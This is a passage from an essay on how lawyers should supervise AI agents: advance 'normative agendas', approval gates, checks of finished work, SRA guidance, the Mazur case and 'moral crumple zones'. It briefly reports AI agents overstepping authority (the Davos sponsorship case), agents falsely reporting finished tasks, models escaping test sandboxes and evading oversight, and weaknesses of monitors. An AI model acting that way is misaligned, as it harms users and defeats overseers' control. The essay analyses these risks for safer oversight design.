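The group leader could also approve each of the agent's actions correctly and still go wrong. Over a week, the agent declines several meetings, each for a good reason, such as a slot that is already taken. Most of the people it turns away are students seeking supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice and their requests compete with older commitments to journalists and collaborators. The group leader would never have agreed to neglect her students, but no single refusal would have shown her that she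 was doing so. Similarly, in litigation, an agent might reasonably grant the other side a few extra days in each of eight letters, until the client has no time left to prepare for trial. Step-by-step approval is weak against this kind of harm because the reviewer sees the actions one at a time.

Baum and colleagues therefore want the group leader to write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It has four kinds of content:

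- **Purposes:** what the agent should pursue, and which aim wins if two conflict.
- **Authorisation boundaries:** which actions, tools, data and people are off limits.
- **Considerations:** the values and commitments that the agent should weigh when the rules don't settle a case.
- **Escalation triggers:** the conditions on which it must stop and hand the decision back, such as uncertainty, an unfamiliar situation, high stakes or signs of drift across many actions.

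A traffic-light policy lacks these considerations. Suppose the agent may decline unsolicited media requests. That permission should lapse if the journalist is an old collaborator of the group leader, who could not have listed every such exception in advance. Baum and colleagues want the agenda to state reasons that new facts can outweigh, instead of a closed list of rules. A human assistant learns many of these reasons through training and conversations with the boss, who can also check whether the assistant understands why something matters. An agent lacks this professional background, so someone has to write the reasons down. Many of them come with the group leader's roles, just as the duty of confidentiality comes with being a lawyer.

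An agenda has no effect unless something makes the agent follow it. Baum and colleagues describe three ways to do this and expect designers to combine them. Training can make the agent responsive to the reasons in the agenda. Restrictions within its decision process can rule out some actions even if the agent is inclined to take them. External controls, such as monitors and limited permissions, can block or interrupt the agent.

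The agenda then goes through a repeating cycle of three phases. The group leader writes it in the specification phase, and the agent works within it in the runtime phase. In the inspection phase, she reads what the agent did across many actions and compares the pattern with what she would have wanted. Here she discovers the commitment to her students that she had never put in writing, and she adds it to the agenda for the next round. Some inspections might happen at the end of each working day, and others at longer intervals to reveal slower patterns.

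The cycle depends on the person and also on the software, which must store reasons and exceptions, keep records that a human can read, and apply revisions before the next round. Baum and colleagues remark that a system producing a million justifications would fail if nobody could read them, even if each one were correct.

### Answering for harm without fault

Suppose the group leader wrote a good agenda and inspected the results conscientiously, but the agent still leaked a confidential draft in a way nobody could have foreseen. Baum and colleagues hold that she is answerable for the leak, meaning she owes the people affected an explanation. They call this "strict moral answerability" because, like strict liability in law, it doesn't depend on fault.

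The group leader can be answerable for what the agent did without being to blame for it. She might justify what happened by showing that the agent acted rightly, or excuse it by showing that she could not reasonably have known about a gap in the agenda. She is open to blame only if she can do neither. The student or collaborator is entitled to ask her for an explanation even if no one can reconstruct the agent's reasoning.

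The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that a person can't be answerable for a harm unless they had the opportunity, in the situation, to respond to the reasons against it. Baum and colleagues, adopting an argument by their co-author Kiener, reply that the group leader had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against that type of harm, and that writing the agenda was the precaution.

This explains why the lawyer in the Friday example owes her client an account of the failed motion. But the earlier opportunity makes her substantively accountable only if she had the time and information to write a sensible agenda, and a lawyer who accepts the vendor's default settings on her first day may have had neither. Baum and colleagues also leave open who must pay compensation.

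Their account is more precise about where things go wrong. They distinguish four failures, and any of them could have produced the missing court:

- **Specification failure:** nobody told the agent to search every court whose decisions bind the judge. The lawyer or her firm answers for that.
- **Translation failure:** the firm gave the instruction, but the product could not turn it into something the agent could use. Perhaps its settings offered only a box marked "state courts", which covered the trial courts alone. The vendor answers.
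- **Compliance failure:** the instruction reached the agent intact and the agent skipped the court anyway. The vendor answers here too.
- **Inspection failure:** the log listed the courts searched, and nobody read it. The lawyer answers, unless the log was unreadable, in which case the fault lies in the design.

Several parties can be fully answerable for the same harm. In this view, holding a vendor largely responsible wouldn't make the lawyer less responsible.

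### Where the agent should stop

An agenda must specify when the agent has to refer a decision to a person, and the most obvious case is an action that can't be undone. Nannini and colleagues argue that reviewing work afterwards may not be enough when the agent emails third parties, moves money or changes a live database. Where the remaining risk would be unacceptable, they want a confirmation prompt before the action, a way to undo it if the technology allows, and limits that the organisation using the agent can adjust.

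Irreversibility alone is a poor guide to which of an agent's actions need a lawyer's approval. Nobody can unsend an email confirming a meeting, but few lawyers would want to approve each one. A missed deadline can be as final as a bad filing, and an agent can cause one by doing nothing. Nannini and colleagues sensibly ask providers to document the consequences of holding an action as well as those of performing it. The rule should also name someone else who can decide when the approving lawyer can't be reached, such as during a flight.

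Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, adds effects on third parties, significant sums of money and legal consequences to the list. In one of its cases, from the *New York Times*, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. The man had authorised it to seek access but had never considered buying it. He could not pay for the sponsorship, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend.

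Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard" for American tort law that would give developers the duty to prevent this. The agent would have to describe any high-risk action and get the user's confirmation before taking it. It would also have to show sources and uncertainty, check during long tasks that it is still pursuing the user's goals, and keep logs that reveal tampering. A judge could more easily determine whether a developer had built these features than whether an AI's output was reasonable.

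Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex already have permission systems that can require approval before the agent runs commands or uses the network. Yao points out that these approval requirements are based on technical risk, but the legally important actions may be different ones. For example, an email that acknowledges a debt is technically trivial to send.

Yao lets users relax the gates. If a user knowingly puts an agent into an autonomous mode, a court could assign more of the fault to that user, provided the waiver is specific and proportionate to the risk. A general permission to "send replies autonomously" would not excuse a design that let the agent publish false accusations. These proposals concern compensation, and Yao has not tested them against court decisions. A lawyer who waived a gate would still owe her professional duties in full.

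Lawyers also need agents to stop before disclosing confidential information. The Secretary Agent sends an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen correspondents, each time because it is relevant to the conversation, and so spreads confidential work far more widely than the group leader would allow. A legal agent can disclose a secret without sending a message, by typing the client's name and the weak point of the defence into an outside search service. A stop before every email wouldn't catch that, so it would be better to prevent the agent from including client details in outside searches.

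### Holding one action and enforcing the rest

A stop that freezes the whole job also delays work that doesn't depend on the decision, and Nannini and colleagues expect organisations to respond by removing stops. They propose software that traces which planned actions depend on one another. When an action needs a decision, the software suspends it and any actions that rely on its result, while other work continues. After a person decides, the software rechecks the suspended actions against the current situation before letting them run. They also want the software to set the level of oversight for each action, so that a credit assessment close to the cut-off would get more attention than a clear one. In April 2026, they wrote that no existing enforcement system met this last requirement.

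They insist that limits must operate outside the language model. An instruction such as "do not delete files" is, in their words, "a natural language suggestion" that the model may not follow. Its training may even have rewarded it for evading oversight. An agent that summarises emails should therefore be able to read the inbox but not to send or delete anything. Similarly, a firm that wants no motion filed without a lawyer's decision should not give the agent the court-filing password.

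Other software can monitor for the triggers. *A Supervisory AI Agent Approach to Responsible Use of GenAI* (Ma and Nay, 2024) proposes supervisory agents that work like the alarms that call a driver back to the wheel of a self-driving car. Ma and Nay demonstrated the idea on a chatbot for regulatory questions. One supervisor sent the question and answer to a lawyer if it judged the question to be outside the chatbot's field. Another ended the conversation if it detected an attack, and a third did so if it detected personal data with at least moderate confidence. The article gives no error rates, and Nay is the founder and chief executive of Norm Ai, whose platform uses specialised agents for regulatory work. The personal data check would also be useless on most client matters because nearly every file contains such data, so a legal agent's supervisor would need to check where the data was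 going.

Newer products check actions as well as text. Claude Code has "hooks" that can allow a tool call, deny it, or refer it to a person. Microsoft argued to NIST, the US standards institute, that only high-impact or uncertain actions should reach human reviewers, and cited the AI Approvals feature in its Copilot Studio. Ordinary code can enforce a fixed rule such as a spending cap, but judging whether a letter concedes too much takes a model. The checking model may share the blind spots of the model it checks. If both rely on a database that lacks the appeal court's decisions, for example, both will wrongly mark the research as complete. Experiments are needed to determine whether such checkers do better than human approvers.

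### The motion again

The motion to dismiss would look different under this scheme. The table shows a possible set of rules.

| Action | What happens | Who set the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Search case law and read this client's file | Runs, with a log of every court searched | The lawyer |
| Open another client's file | Impossible, because the agent has no access | The firm |
| Put client details into an outside search service | Blocked | The firm |
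| Find evidence that could defeat the motion | Stops the work that depends on it | The lawyer |
| Draft and revise | Runs | The lawyer |
| Order a paid transcript above a set price | Stops for approval | The firm |
| Email the client or the other side | Stops for release | The firm |
| File the motion | Stops, because only the lawyer can log in | The firm |

On Monday, the lawyer writes the agenda, which gives the purpose as having the claim dismissed as out of time. She notes that the client hopes to settle next month, so the draft shouldn't attack the plaintiff's honesty. She also writes that the agent must look for authority both for and against the motion. She would want the opposing authority anyway, because the ABA's Model Rule 3.3 requires lawyers to tell the court about any directly adverse authority they know of in the controlling jurisdiction that the other side has not disclosed.

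The agent runs its forty searches without interrupting the lawyer. When it reaches the allegation that her client acknowledged the debt by email, it stops work on the limitation argument but continues with the procedural history and the exhibits. She calls the client, learns that the email is real, and asks for research on acknowledged debts. After she lets the agent resume the limitation argument, it rechecks the outline, which was written as if the limitation period had run without a break. If the motion still seems worth making, she reads the finished draft and files it herself.

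She has made about as many decisions as she would have with a glass box. On a single motion, setting limits in advance therefore prevents few interruptions and adds the work of writing the agenda. But the stops come at better moments, when the agent has found something or is about to affect someone, rather than after each task. Most of the savings come later, because the firm writes its own rules once and applies them to every matter.

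None of this guarantees that the agent will find the appeal court's decision, so the firm still needs a rule that every search must cover all the binding courts.

### When the limits fail

Somebody has to think of that rule first. Baum and colleagues accept that no agenda will be complete, and ask only that its owner be able to revise it as inspection exposes the gaps. This works well for a secretary that declines meetings every week, but less well for a client with only one motion. If a gap in the agenda loses that motion, the revision can help only later clients. Baum and colleagues also suggest testing a draft agenda on simulated or isolated runs, which a law firm could do with closed cases, where it already knows which authorities mattered.

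An agent can also do harm within limits that looked reasonable. Nannini and colleagues cite a survey of attacks on agents which found that current defences don't prevent an agent from doing damage with permissions it legitimately holds. The extra days granted in eight separate letters are a milder example. Baum and colleagues concede that it is partly luck whether an agenda anticipates what turns out to matter. They reply that the owner is answerable either way and that bad luck doesn't become fault, because she can still offer an excuse. That is fair as moral philosophy, but a disciplinary panel that already knows how the case ended may find it harder to separate an unlucky agenda from a careless one.

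The agent may also ignore the limits. Legal Futures' *Legal agentic AI and the problem of rule-bending or breaking* (2026) discusses whether "rogue" behaviour by general-purpose models has lessons for legal practice. One lesson comes from an experiment that Baum and colleagues cite, in which researchers attacked agents in live use and catalogued eleven kinds of failure. Some agents reported finishing a task when the system showed that they had not. A lawyer who inspects only the agent's account would miss this, so the log has to come from software that the agent doesn't control.

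Baum and colleagues conclude from such results that if high-risk agents need oversight of this kind and current products can't support it, organisations should postpone using them. They think the evidence suggests that current products do fall short. Most law firms' agents are not high-risk under the EU's AI Act, so the conclusion doesn't directly apply to them. It is still awkward for anyone who presents advance limits as a practical alternative to approvals.

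An agenda and a schedule of inspections can also create an illusion of control, and Baum and colleagues admit that both can decline into "oversight theatre". They claim only that their scheme makes the pretence easier to detect, because an outsider can see whether the agenda contains real reasons and whether anyone examined patterns across many actions. A simple test is to ask when the firm last changed an agenda because of something it found. A firm that uses the same text for every matter and has never revised it probably isn't inspecting much.

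Rare interruptions also have a drawback. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of automated systems wears down the skills that overseers need. A lawyer whom the agent consults twice a week may give each question her full attention but no longer know the file well enough to answer it. They propose designing agents and working routines that keep people practising their judgment, which would use up some of the time saved. Yao adds that users may grow used to confirmation gates too, and calls for experiments.

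Baum and colleagues' account of responsibility covers one person supervising agents, and they say it needs further work before it can apply to several people who share oversight or to an institution. This is the largest gap for law firms, because a lawsuit usually involves a client, a partner, an associate and a firm with its own policies. In the table above, the firm wrote most of the rules, but the lawyer must answer to the judge for the motion. At a minimum, she needs to know what those rules are and who is allowed to change them.

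## The case for checking the finished work

A judge who receives a motion sees only the document and the name of the lawyer who signed it, not the agent's rules, searches or approvals. On one view of accountability, lawyers should also focus on the finished work and check it thoroughly, because they answer for what leaves the office. The firm should make sure that the process behind the work is sound in general, but nobody has to approve each of the agent's searches.

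Courts already treat false citations this way. Akber Datoo, who co-chairs the Law Society's technology and law committee, observes in the Law Gazette that what matters to them is that a lawyer put the false citation before the court, regardless of how the error arose.

### The junior lawyer

Defenders of large approval steps already compare an agent to a junior lawyer, and the best argument for checking the finished work extends that comparison. If a partner can supervise a junior without approving each search, she may not need to approve each stage either, as long as she reads what he produces. *Human-in-the-loop*, by the London law firm Macfarlanes, compares generative AI to a junior team member who drafts, summarises and spots issues for experienced lawyers to validate. If checking the finished work is good enough for a trainee in his first month, anyone who wants a lawyer to approve every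 step of an agent's work has to explain why the agent needs closer supervision.

Macfarlanes also recommends "clear checkpoints within the workflow", so the analogy with supervising juniors doesn't rule out earlier checks. Partners check some juniors' work halfway through a task and others' only at the end.

The SRA's *Effective supervision* guidance, which the regulator rewrote in June 2026, covers when to check only the finished work and when to check it along the way. The amount of checking depends on the risk to the client, the judgement the work requires and the experience of the person doing it. For advisory or transactional work, delivery of the final "product" may be the only key stage at which the supervisor should see it. In more complex work, the supervisor should see enough of the matter as it progresses to oversee it. A solicitor could therefore wait until the end to check a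 simple contract, but probably not a contested motion that depends on one email from the client.

### What the check involves

The SRA expects a check to cover the accuracy of the legal work, whether it meets the client's needs, the firm's policies, any ethical issues and file management. For the motion to dismiss, the lawyer would open every authority, read the passage the draft relies on, and confirm that no later decision has overruled it. She would check each date against the contract and the complaint rather than the agent's summary, which may contain the same mistake. She would also ask whether the motion suits a client who hopes to settle next month.

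Lawyers can miss even an obvious check like opening the cited authorities. According to the Law Gazette, checking the original citations in *Cork v Smith* would have caught the errors in documents that an associate at Pinsent Masons produced with AI, and the lawyers responsible for the case didn't know the associate had used it.

The lawyer can read a sample of routine bulk work. The SRA accepts a small sample if the work is standardised and broadly low-risk, provided the sample includes work the supervisee did not ask the supervisor to look at. This condition is important with agents because a lawyer who reads only the contracts the agent flags as uncertain never tests whether it flags the right ones.

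Sampling finds repeated faults more easily than isolated ones. Suppose an agent makes an isolated mistake in 2% of its contract summaries. A lawyer who reads 20 summaries at random has about a 33% chance of coming across one (1 − 0.98²⁰), and she would have to read about 150 for a 95% chance. But a fault in a template or a setting recurs in every document that uses it, so one careful reading can expose it.

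Checking the finished work has to include comparing it with its source. In a fictional case study from the SRA, six paralegals at a conveyancing firm use a detailed template to advise clients on leases from one housing developer. The developer changes its standard terms, but the firm doesn't update the template. The paralegals don't realise that they need to read the leases as well, and the supervising partner looks at their work only when one of them asks for help with a difficult question. Nobody notices the problem for more than five years, and the firm is fined £15,000. Comparing one advice letter with its lease would have revealed the problem, which the partner could have missed even after reading a hundred letters without the leases.

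The SRA doesn't accept high volume as an excuse for a small sample. In another case study, a firm whose junior staff handle high-risk work considers it unrealistic for a supervisor to see every file. The SRA replies that the firm should provide enough supervision for that work.

Someone must also be responsible for the process. In the SRA's example of a well-run injury practice, one solicitor writes the standard letters and decides which tasks to delegate. Her staff may summarise a medical expert's report, but she alone decides whether the report supports the claim. The SRA allows supervisors to give instructions for each matter or to use a standard process that refers anything unusual to them, and it expects solicitors to record why they chose the arrangement. Legal Futures' *SRA supervision and AI* (2026) predicts that AI will bring closer scrutiny of whether firms can show that they controlled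 the systems delivering their services. Correct documents alone would be poor evidence of that control.

### Zack Shapiro's practice

Zack Shapiro is an American corporate lawyer whose two-person firm, Rains, serves more than 200 clients, according to the More Than Lawyer podcast episode *How To Create a Claude-Native AI Law Firm with Zack Shapiro* (2026). In early 2026 he published an article on X about running his practice with Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, that got more than seven million views. He has written "skills" for Claude, which are instruction files setting out how he analyses and drafts particular kinds of work.

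In a November 2026 guest post for Legal Futures, Warwick researchers Tom Sorell and Josh Kelsall, with Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, summarise Shapiro's method. Claude does legal research, checks successive versions of a contract for consistency, and drafts replies to the other side in Shapiro's style. It follows a playbook drawn partly from its own analysis of past conversations with him. Shapiro reviews the drafts and needs no associates in between.

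Shapiro's example is an acquisition due to close the next day. At seven in the evening, the buyer's lawyers demanded new terms, including wider exceptions to the indemnities (promises to cover certain losses), and implied that the buyer might walk away. Shapiro uploaded the purchase agreement, the disclosure schedules and the demand letter. Within minutes, Claude found that two of the proposed exceptions contradicted statements the buyer's side had already confirmed in the schedules, and that a third would have weakened the buyer's own protection after closing.

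These are good conditions for checking only the finished work. Shapiro had chosen the three documents, so he knew what Claude was working from and could confirm each contradiction by reading two passages side by side. It would take him much longer to check that Claude hadn't missed a fourth contradiction. He would have had the same problem with an associate, and one successful evening can't show how often either would miss something.

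Claude returns its edits as tracked changes, so Shapiro can compare each one with the earlier text. In a passage quoted by Artificial Lawyer, he explains that Claude writes them into the Word file under his name. This makes him formally accountable for the changes, but someone who opens the file a year later can't tell which ones he thought hard about and which he let through.

Shapiro prefers general-purpose models to legal products, partly because improved versions keep arriving. Sorell, Kelsall and Liakata are concerned about his use of these models and point out that training has not prioritised following rules while carrying out a user's task. They connect this with tests at Anthropic and OpenAI in which models escaped from isolated environments and broke into databases, and ask whether those incidents hold lessons for legal practice.

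Checking only the finished work can miss a breach of professional duty, because many of a lawyer's duties concern how she gets a result. An agent with access to all of a firm's files might prepare for a negotiation by reading a confidential memo that belongs to another client. Even if the resulting draft were excellent, the firm would still have misused the memo, and reading the draft more carefully wouldn't help. On the evening that Shapiro describes, there was less opportunity for this kind of breach because Claude was analysing documents he had uploaded and he was there to review the result. The risk grows with the agent's access, so a firm that wants to check only finished work should keep that access narrow.

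### *Mazur* and delegated work

The leading English case on delegation arose when the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys instructed a second firm, Goldsmith Bowers, to recover more than £50,000 in unpaid fees from two former clients, Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart. The clients discovered that Goldsmith Bowers' head of commercial litigation, who had taken instructions and drafted the claim form, held no practising certificate. They argued that he had unlawfully conducted litigation, which the Legal Services Act 2007 reserves for authorised people. In September 2025, the High Court held that unauthorised staff could support a solicitor who conducted litigation but could not conduct it themselves, even under supervision.

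The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling on 31 March 2026. Foot Anstey's *The Mazur judgment* explains that the judges distinguished the tasks of litigation from "carrying on" litigation, which means directing and controlling those tasks and being responsible for them. Supervised staff may do the tasks if the solicitor keeps both formal responsibility and the professional responsibilities listed in the Act. The solicitor must also exercise proper direction, management, supervision and control, the details of which the court left to regulators. The Law Gazette's *Mazur appeal has been upheld* reports Lady Justice Andrews's warning that a delegate who is not in reality acting for the authorised person commits an offence.

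*Mazur* is about people and applies to AI agents only by analogy. Datoo writes that AI raises a question the case "could not itself answer", because the Act doesn't define when software stops being a solicitor's tool and starts to run part of the litigation. He doubts whether the solicitor named on the file is genuinely conducting the litigation when a system selects the next procedural step, writes the pleading and triggers the filing, with only nominal review by that solicitor.

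The analogy therefore only partly supports the case for final checks. A solicitor can be responsible for work without approving each part beforehand, but her signature at the end doesn't prove that she directed it. The Law Society's *Mazur and the conduct of litigation* advises firms to keep records showing that authorised people exercise their responsibility for key formal steps and strategic decisions. If an agent chose the limitation argument and the lawyer only found no errors in it, the firm would have trouble producing such a record.

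The SRA's head of innovation policy, Aisling O'Connell, writes in *Agentic AI in legal services* that the risks of agents are "arguably even higher" than those of earlier AI because agents do more complex tasks with less direct oversight. She repeats the SRA's position that solicitors remain accountable, and reports advice from Lisa McClory of the law firm CMS that someone should be accountable for the system and have enough information, such as data logs, to do that job. None of these statements specifies when an agent has to stop and wait for a solicitor's approval.

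The Bar Standards Board (2026), which regulates barristers, is warier. In its May guidance, it puts agentic AI at the high-risk end of its scale and advises "absolute caution", according to Legal Cheek (2026). It also puts drafting with AI at that end, so its concern isn't limited to software that takes actions.

### How far an agent resembles a junior

The SRA thinks supervision should always include some direct discussion with the person doing the work, as well as reading documents. An agent can answer questions too, but its account of its own work can be wrong, so the lawyer would do better to check the log. She also loses the doubts a good junior would mention without being asked, such as not being quite happy with one of the cases.

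Baum and colleagues would have someone write down the reasons that a junior absorbs through training, and Shapiro's skills files are an attempt to do this. He compares a firm's playbook to a recipe, and encoding his own judgment to teaching someone to cook. Artificial Lawyer calls the skills "recipes", which seems more accurate. When a file leaves something out, the lawyer depends on the model's general training, which is where Sorell, Kelsall and Liakata see the weakness.

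A junior also has a career to lose, so he has a reason to be careful before the partner reads his work. If an unauthorised employee in effect takes over a case, the SRA will consider action against that employee as well as the solicitor or firm. It can't discipline an AI agent, so the threat of discipline falls entirely on people who may not have seen the mistake being made.

Trust in an AI agent also builds up differently from trust in a junior. The SRA allows lighter checks on someone with a long record of doing similar work well. The frequent new versions that Shapiro welcomes interrupt that record, since a new model may fail where the old one didn't. But a firm can repeat its tests on closed cases with each new version, which it couldn't reasonably ask of a junior. Those tests give it some grounds for lighter checks, while a firm that relies on its experience with the previous version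 has less reason to lighten its checks than it may assume.

### Too late, or out of sight

A final check can also come after the harm. In *Governing agentic AI in legal practice*, Walker contrasts a model that drafts a clause incorrectly, which a lawyer can still correct, with an agent that drafts the same clause, updates the contract and emails it to the client. The client may rely on the email before anyone reviews the matter.

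Defenders of final checks can answer this objection by treating everything that leaves the office as a finished product, including a two-line email. Some firms already do this with their staff. The SRA lists as good practice a rule that a partner or senior solicitor must sign off every court document before it goes out. Applied to an agent, the rule would make it stop before consequential actions, but the lawyer still wouldn't check the research and drafting until they were done.

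Omissions are harder to catch. In the Friday example, opening all fourteen authorities would not have shown the lawyer that the appeal court was missing, though her own search for recent appellate decisions on acknowledged debts might have taken only twenty minutes.

Lawyers have no such shortcut for a large body of evidence. Suppose that *Acme v. Globex* involves 3,000 documents and the agent could not read sixty scanned letters. The finished motion would look the same whether those letters were irrelevant or contained an admission that defeats it. A list of the files that failed to open would alert the lawyer in a minute, but the motion would not include that list.

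## The case that approval shifts blame onto the reviewer

The lawyer would see a list of the files that failed to open only if someone at the vendor had decided that the agent should produce one. The people who build and buy a legal agent make many such decisions before any lawyer reviews its work, and an approval log rarely records them. Some critics conclude that requiring a lawyer's approval puts the blame for mistakes on the lawyer without giving them the means to prevent those mistakes. A single signature on the finished work can have the same effect, but forty recorded approvals make it easier to assign blame.

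### The nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology's reputation by leaving the human operator with the blame. People attribute the failure to someone who had limited control over the system and pay less attention to those who designed and managed it.

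One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then opened and jammed, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the reactor, so the operators judged it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

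Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But the pipe had been giving trouble for weeks, and the plant's managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor. They had also told workers to test the valves in a way that cut corners. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it mainly on "human error" in a front-page headline. Elish observes that this phrase usually refers to the operator's error, not the designer's.

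Official rules can shift blame in the same way. Discussing the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, Elish also points out that American certification standards count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Research shows that people handle these sudden handovers badly, but under those standards, if the autopilot hands over on time, only the pilot can have failed. Similarly, if a legal software contract promises only a draft for a lawyer to verify, any error that reaches the court is by definition the lawyer's failure to verify.

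The argument holds only if the reviewer had less control than the blame implies and other people had at least as much control as the reviewer. Some bad approvals don't meet those conditions. A lawyer who approves a citation to an invented case could have found the error by looking the case up, so blaming her is fair.

Elish also describes accidents in which the blame went to the manufacturer. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had delivered no dose. Only patients' reports of pain could have alerted the technician. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. A lawyer whose screen doesn't show that a court is missing is in a similar position to the technician, but she can't expect the same outcome, because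 professional rules make her answerable before anyone investigates.

Elish writes about public perceptions of blame rather than theories of legal liability, but she mentions that operators tend to become "liability sponges" who fill gaps in accountability. This can happen only if the law makes it hard to hold anyone else liable, and contract law and the professional rules together make that likely in American legal practice. A vendor can usually limit its liability to a law firm by contract. The firm's lawyers can't easily do the same with their client, because the ABA's Model Rule 1.8(h) forbids a lawyer to limit malpractice liability in advance unless the client is independently represented in making the agreement. The firm therefore tends to bear the loss instead of the vendor.

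### Permission to use a bad tool

Oversight requirements may also do harm before anything goes wrong. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents, of which 23 were passed or proposed laws. Many of them treat an algorithm as acceptable if a person has some control over the final decision. Washington State, for example, lets public agencies use facial recognition in certain cases if high-impact decisions receive "meaningful human review". Green uses "oversight" to mean human judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result, such as a judge deciding whether to follow a risk score and release a defendant before trial. A lawyer who approves an AI agent's work step by step has the same kind of job.

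Green finds that most research suggests people can't reliably do the checking these policies expect of them. The policies still make the algorithms look safe, so agencies can adopt a tool without establishing whether it is accurate enough or suited to the decision. If the tool causes harm, the vendor and the agency can blame the low-level employee who was supposed to catch the mistake.

The second part of this argument depends on the first, which is an empirical claim. If lawyers reliably caught agents' errors, it would make sense to allow agents on the condition that a lawyer approves their work. Green's evidence comes from older algorithms, mostly ones that make predictions about people, so it doesn't settle how well lawyers review an agent's research.

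NexLaw's case for the glass box has the structure that Green criticises, because the lawyer's approval would make using the agent permissible regardless of whether the agent worked well. Green notes that much of the analysis also applies outside government. But a law firm's clients can leave or sue, which gives the firm a commercial reason to care whether its tools work that a welfare agency may lack.

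### Forty approvals before six o'clock

Suppose a large firm is preparing the motion to dismiss. An associate receives the agent's work at 4 p.m. on the day it is due, and the partner wants it by six. The product asks for forty approvals, which leaves three minutes for each. Step 12 reads "State appellate decisions searched, 14 relevant." The product's database stopped receiving the appeal court's decisions in January, when the vendor's licence for them lapsed. A support page on the vendor's website mentions this.

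The associate approves all forty steps. The partner sees forty ticks in the log, reads the motion for style and signs it. The motion fails because of the appeal court's decision from the spring. Under the firm's contract with the vendor, the firm must verify all output, and the vendor isn't liable for losses from relying on it. The contract also caps the vendor's total liability at a year's fees.

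| | What they knew | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Associate | What the forty screens displayed | Run her own search, or told the partner what she hadn't checked |
| Partner | That one person had two hours for the review | Given her more time or help, or asked which searches she had repeated |
| The firm's technology committee | The contract terms, and that it had never asked which courts the product covered | Tested the product on closed cases, negotiated the terms or bought something else |
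| Vendor | That the decisions were missing | Renewed the licence, or put a warning in step 12 |

The vendor knew the most and could have prevented the mistake with one sentence on the screen. The log consists almost entirely of the associate's decisions, including one about the search that failed, even though she knew the least.

The reviewer shares some of the blame. She had two hours, and her own search might have taken twenty minutes. Under Model Rule 5.2, junior lawyers remain bound by the professional rules even when they act on a superior's instructions. The rule protects them if they follow the superior's reasonable answer to an arguable question of professional duty, but nobody at this firm had asked such a question. Still, her search was the one check that would have worked, and spending twenty minutes on it would have left her two and a half minutes for each of the forty approvals.

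The consequences would fall on different people. The client would normally sue the firm, whose insurer would probably pay most of a successful claim. The judge would look first to the partner who signed. Most American states discipline individual lawyers, not firms, so a complaint to the bar could name the partner, the associate or both, but not the technology committee as a body. The associate may be most at risk inside the firm, where the partner can open the log and decide whose carelessness lost the motion.

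Ankita Upadhyay, a senior director at Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI, warns of "accountability diffusion", in which responsibility spreads too thinly (Butler, 2026, *How to evolve toward agentic AI in legal settings*). After an agent has made a chain of decisions, people find it hard to tell where the lawyer's judgment ended. The conduct rules assume that lawyers make every material decision, so this uncertainty can leave the lawyer legally exposed. The warning is compatible with Elish's account, in which control spreads across many people but responsibility doesn't.

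### The Law Society's two reports

The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, published two reports on agents in 2026. The first, *The future of agentic AI in legal practice*, is about whether firms and courts might one day negotiate with AI systems that behave more like organisations than tools. The Law Society's *Artificial intelligence (AI) and lawtech* page gives its date as 14 April, but Tombs (2026), who reviewed it for the technology law society SCL, gives February.

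According to Tombs, the report uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for lawyers who are responsible for output they can't meaningfully audit. One interviewee calls this a "gaping hole" in the regulatory framework. The report also lists unresolved professional indemnity arrangements among the barriers to adoption. It offers no real solution beyond keeping a lawyer in the loop, which Tombs considers a procedural answer to a structural problem. Tombs also thinks the report isn't critical enough of the profession's motives, since the profession insists on a lawyer in the loop partly for safety and partly to preserve billable hours.

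The second report covers courts, tribunals and alternative dispute resolution. Hilborne (2026), in *Agentic AI could become “default doorway” into justice system*, writes that the researchers reviewed developments in four countries and interviewed 19 people at the leading edge of legal AI and 11 experts on the justice system. They suggest that the difficult question may become "where human accountability begins and ends" when a decision results from a chain of human and machine actions. They also apply this to judges, suggesting that if an AI system finds the authorities, frames the questions and ranks the arguments, who signs the judgment may matter less than who or what shaped how it was reached.

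Both reports rely on interviews and forecasts, so they are better evidence of what people in the profession expect than of how often lawyers are unfairly blamed. The Law Society hasn't concluded that lawyers should be responsible for less. Hilborne reports that its representative, Brett Dixon, believes legal judgement cannot be delegated.

### Moving responsibility towards control

In the example, the vendor knew about the gap, so one remedy is to require vendors and the firms that deploy their products to support the reviewer. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day workshop of thirty experts in Valencia. Sterz and colleagues require an overseer to have power and knowledge, and Jenkins and colleagues add the authority to act and procedures for escalating a problem. An agent can make all of these hard to provide, because the important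 event may have happened in an earlier search and another company may hold the logs.

Jenkins and colleagues want researchers to develop models that identify who controls each part of an agent's work, what evidence would show that party's contribution to an incident, and when a duty to monitor, intervene or compensate passes to someone else. At the associate's firm, this would have meant recording that the vendor controlled database coverage before anyone used the product.

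European law already divides some of these duties. Nannini and colleagues explain that under the AI Act, the company that makes a general-purpose model, the one that builds an agent on it and the organisation that deploys the agent can each have separate obligations. But the obligations for high-risk systems won't cover most law firms' client work. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and doesn't require proof of fault, but it compensates people only for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a client who loses money because a motion failed would get nothing from it. Yao's proposed Reasonable Agent Standard would apply to developers through American tort law.

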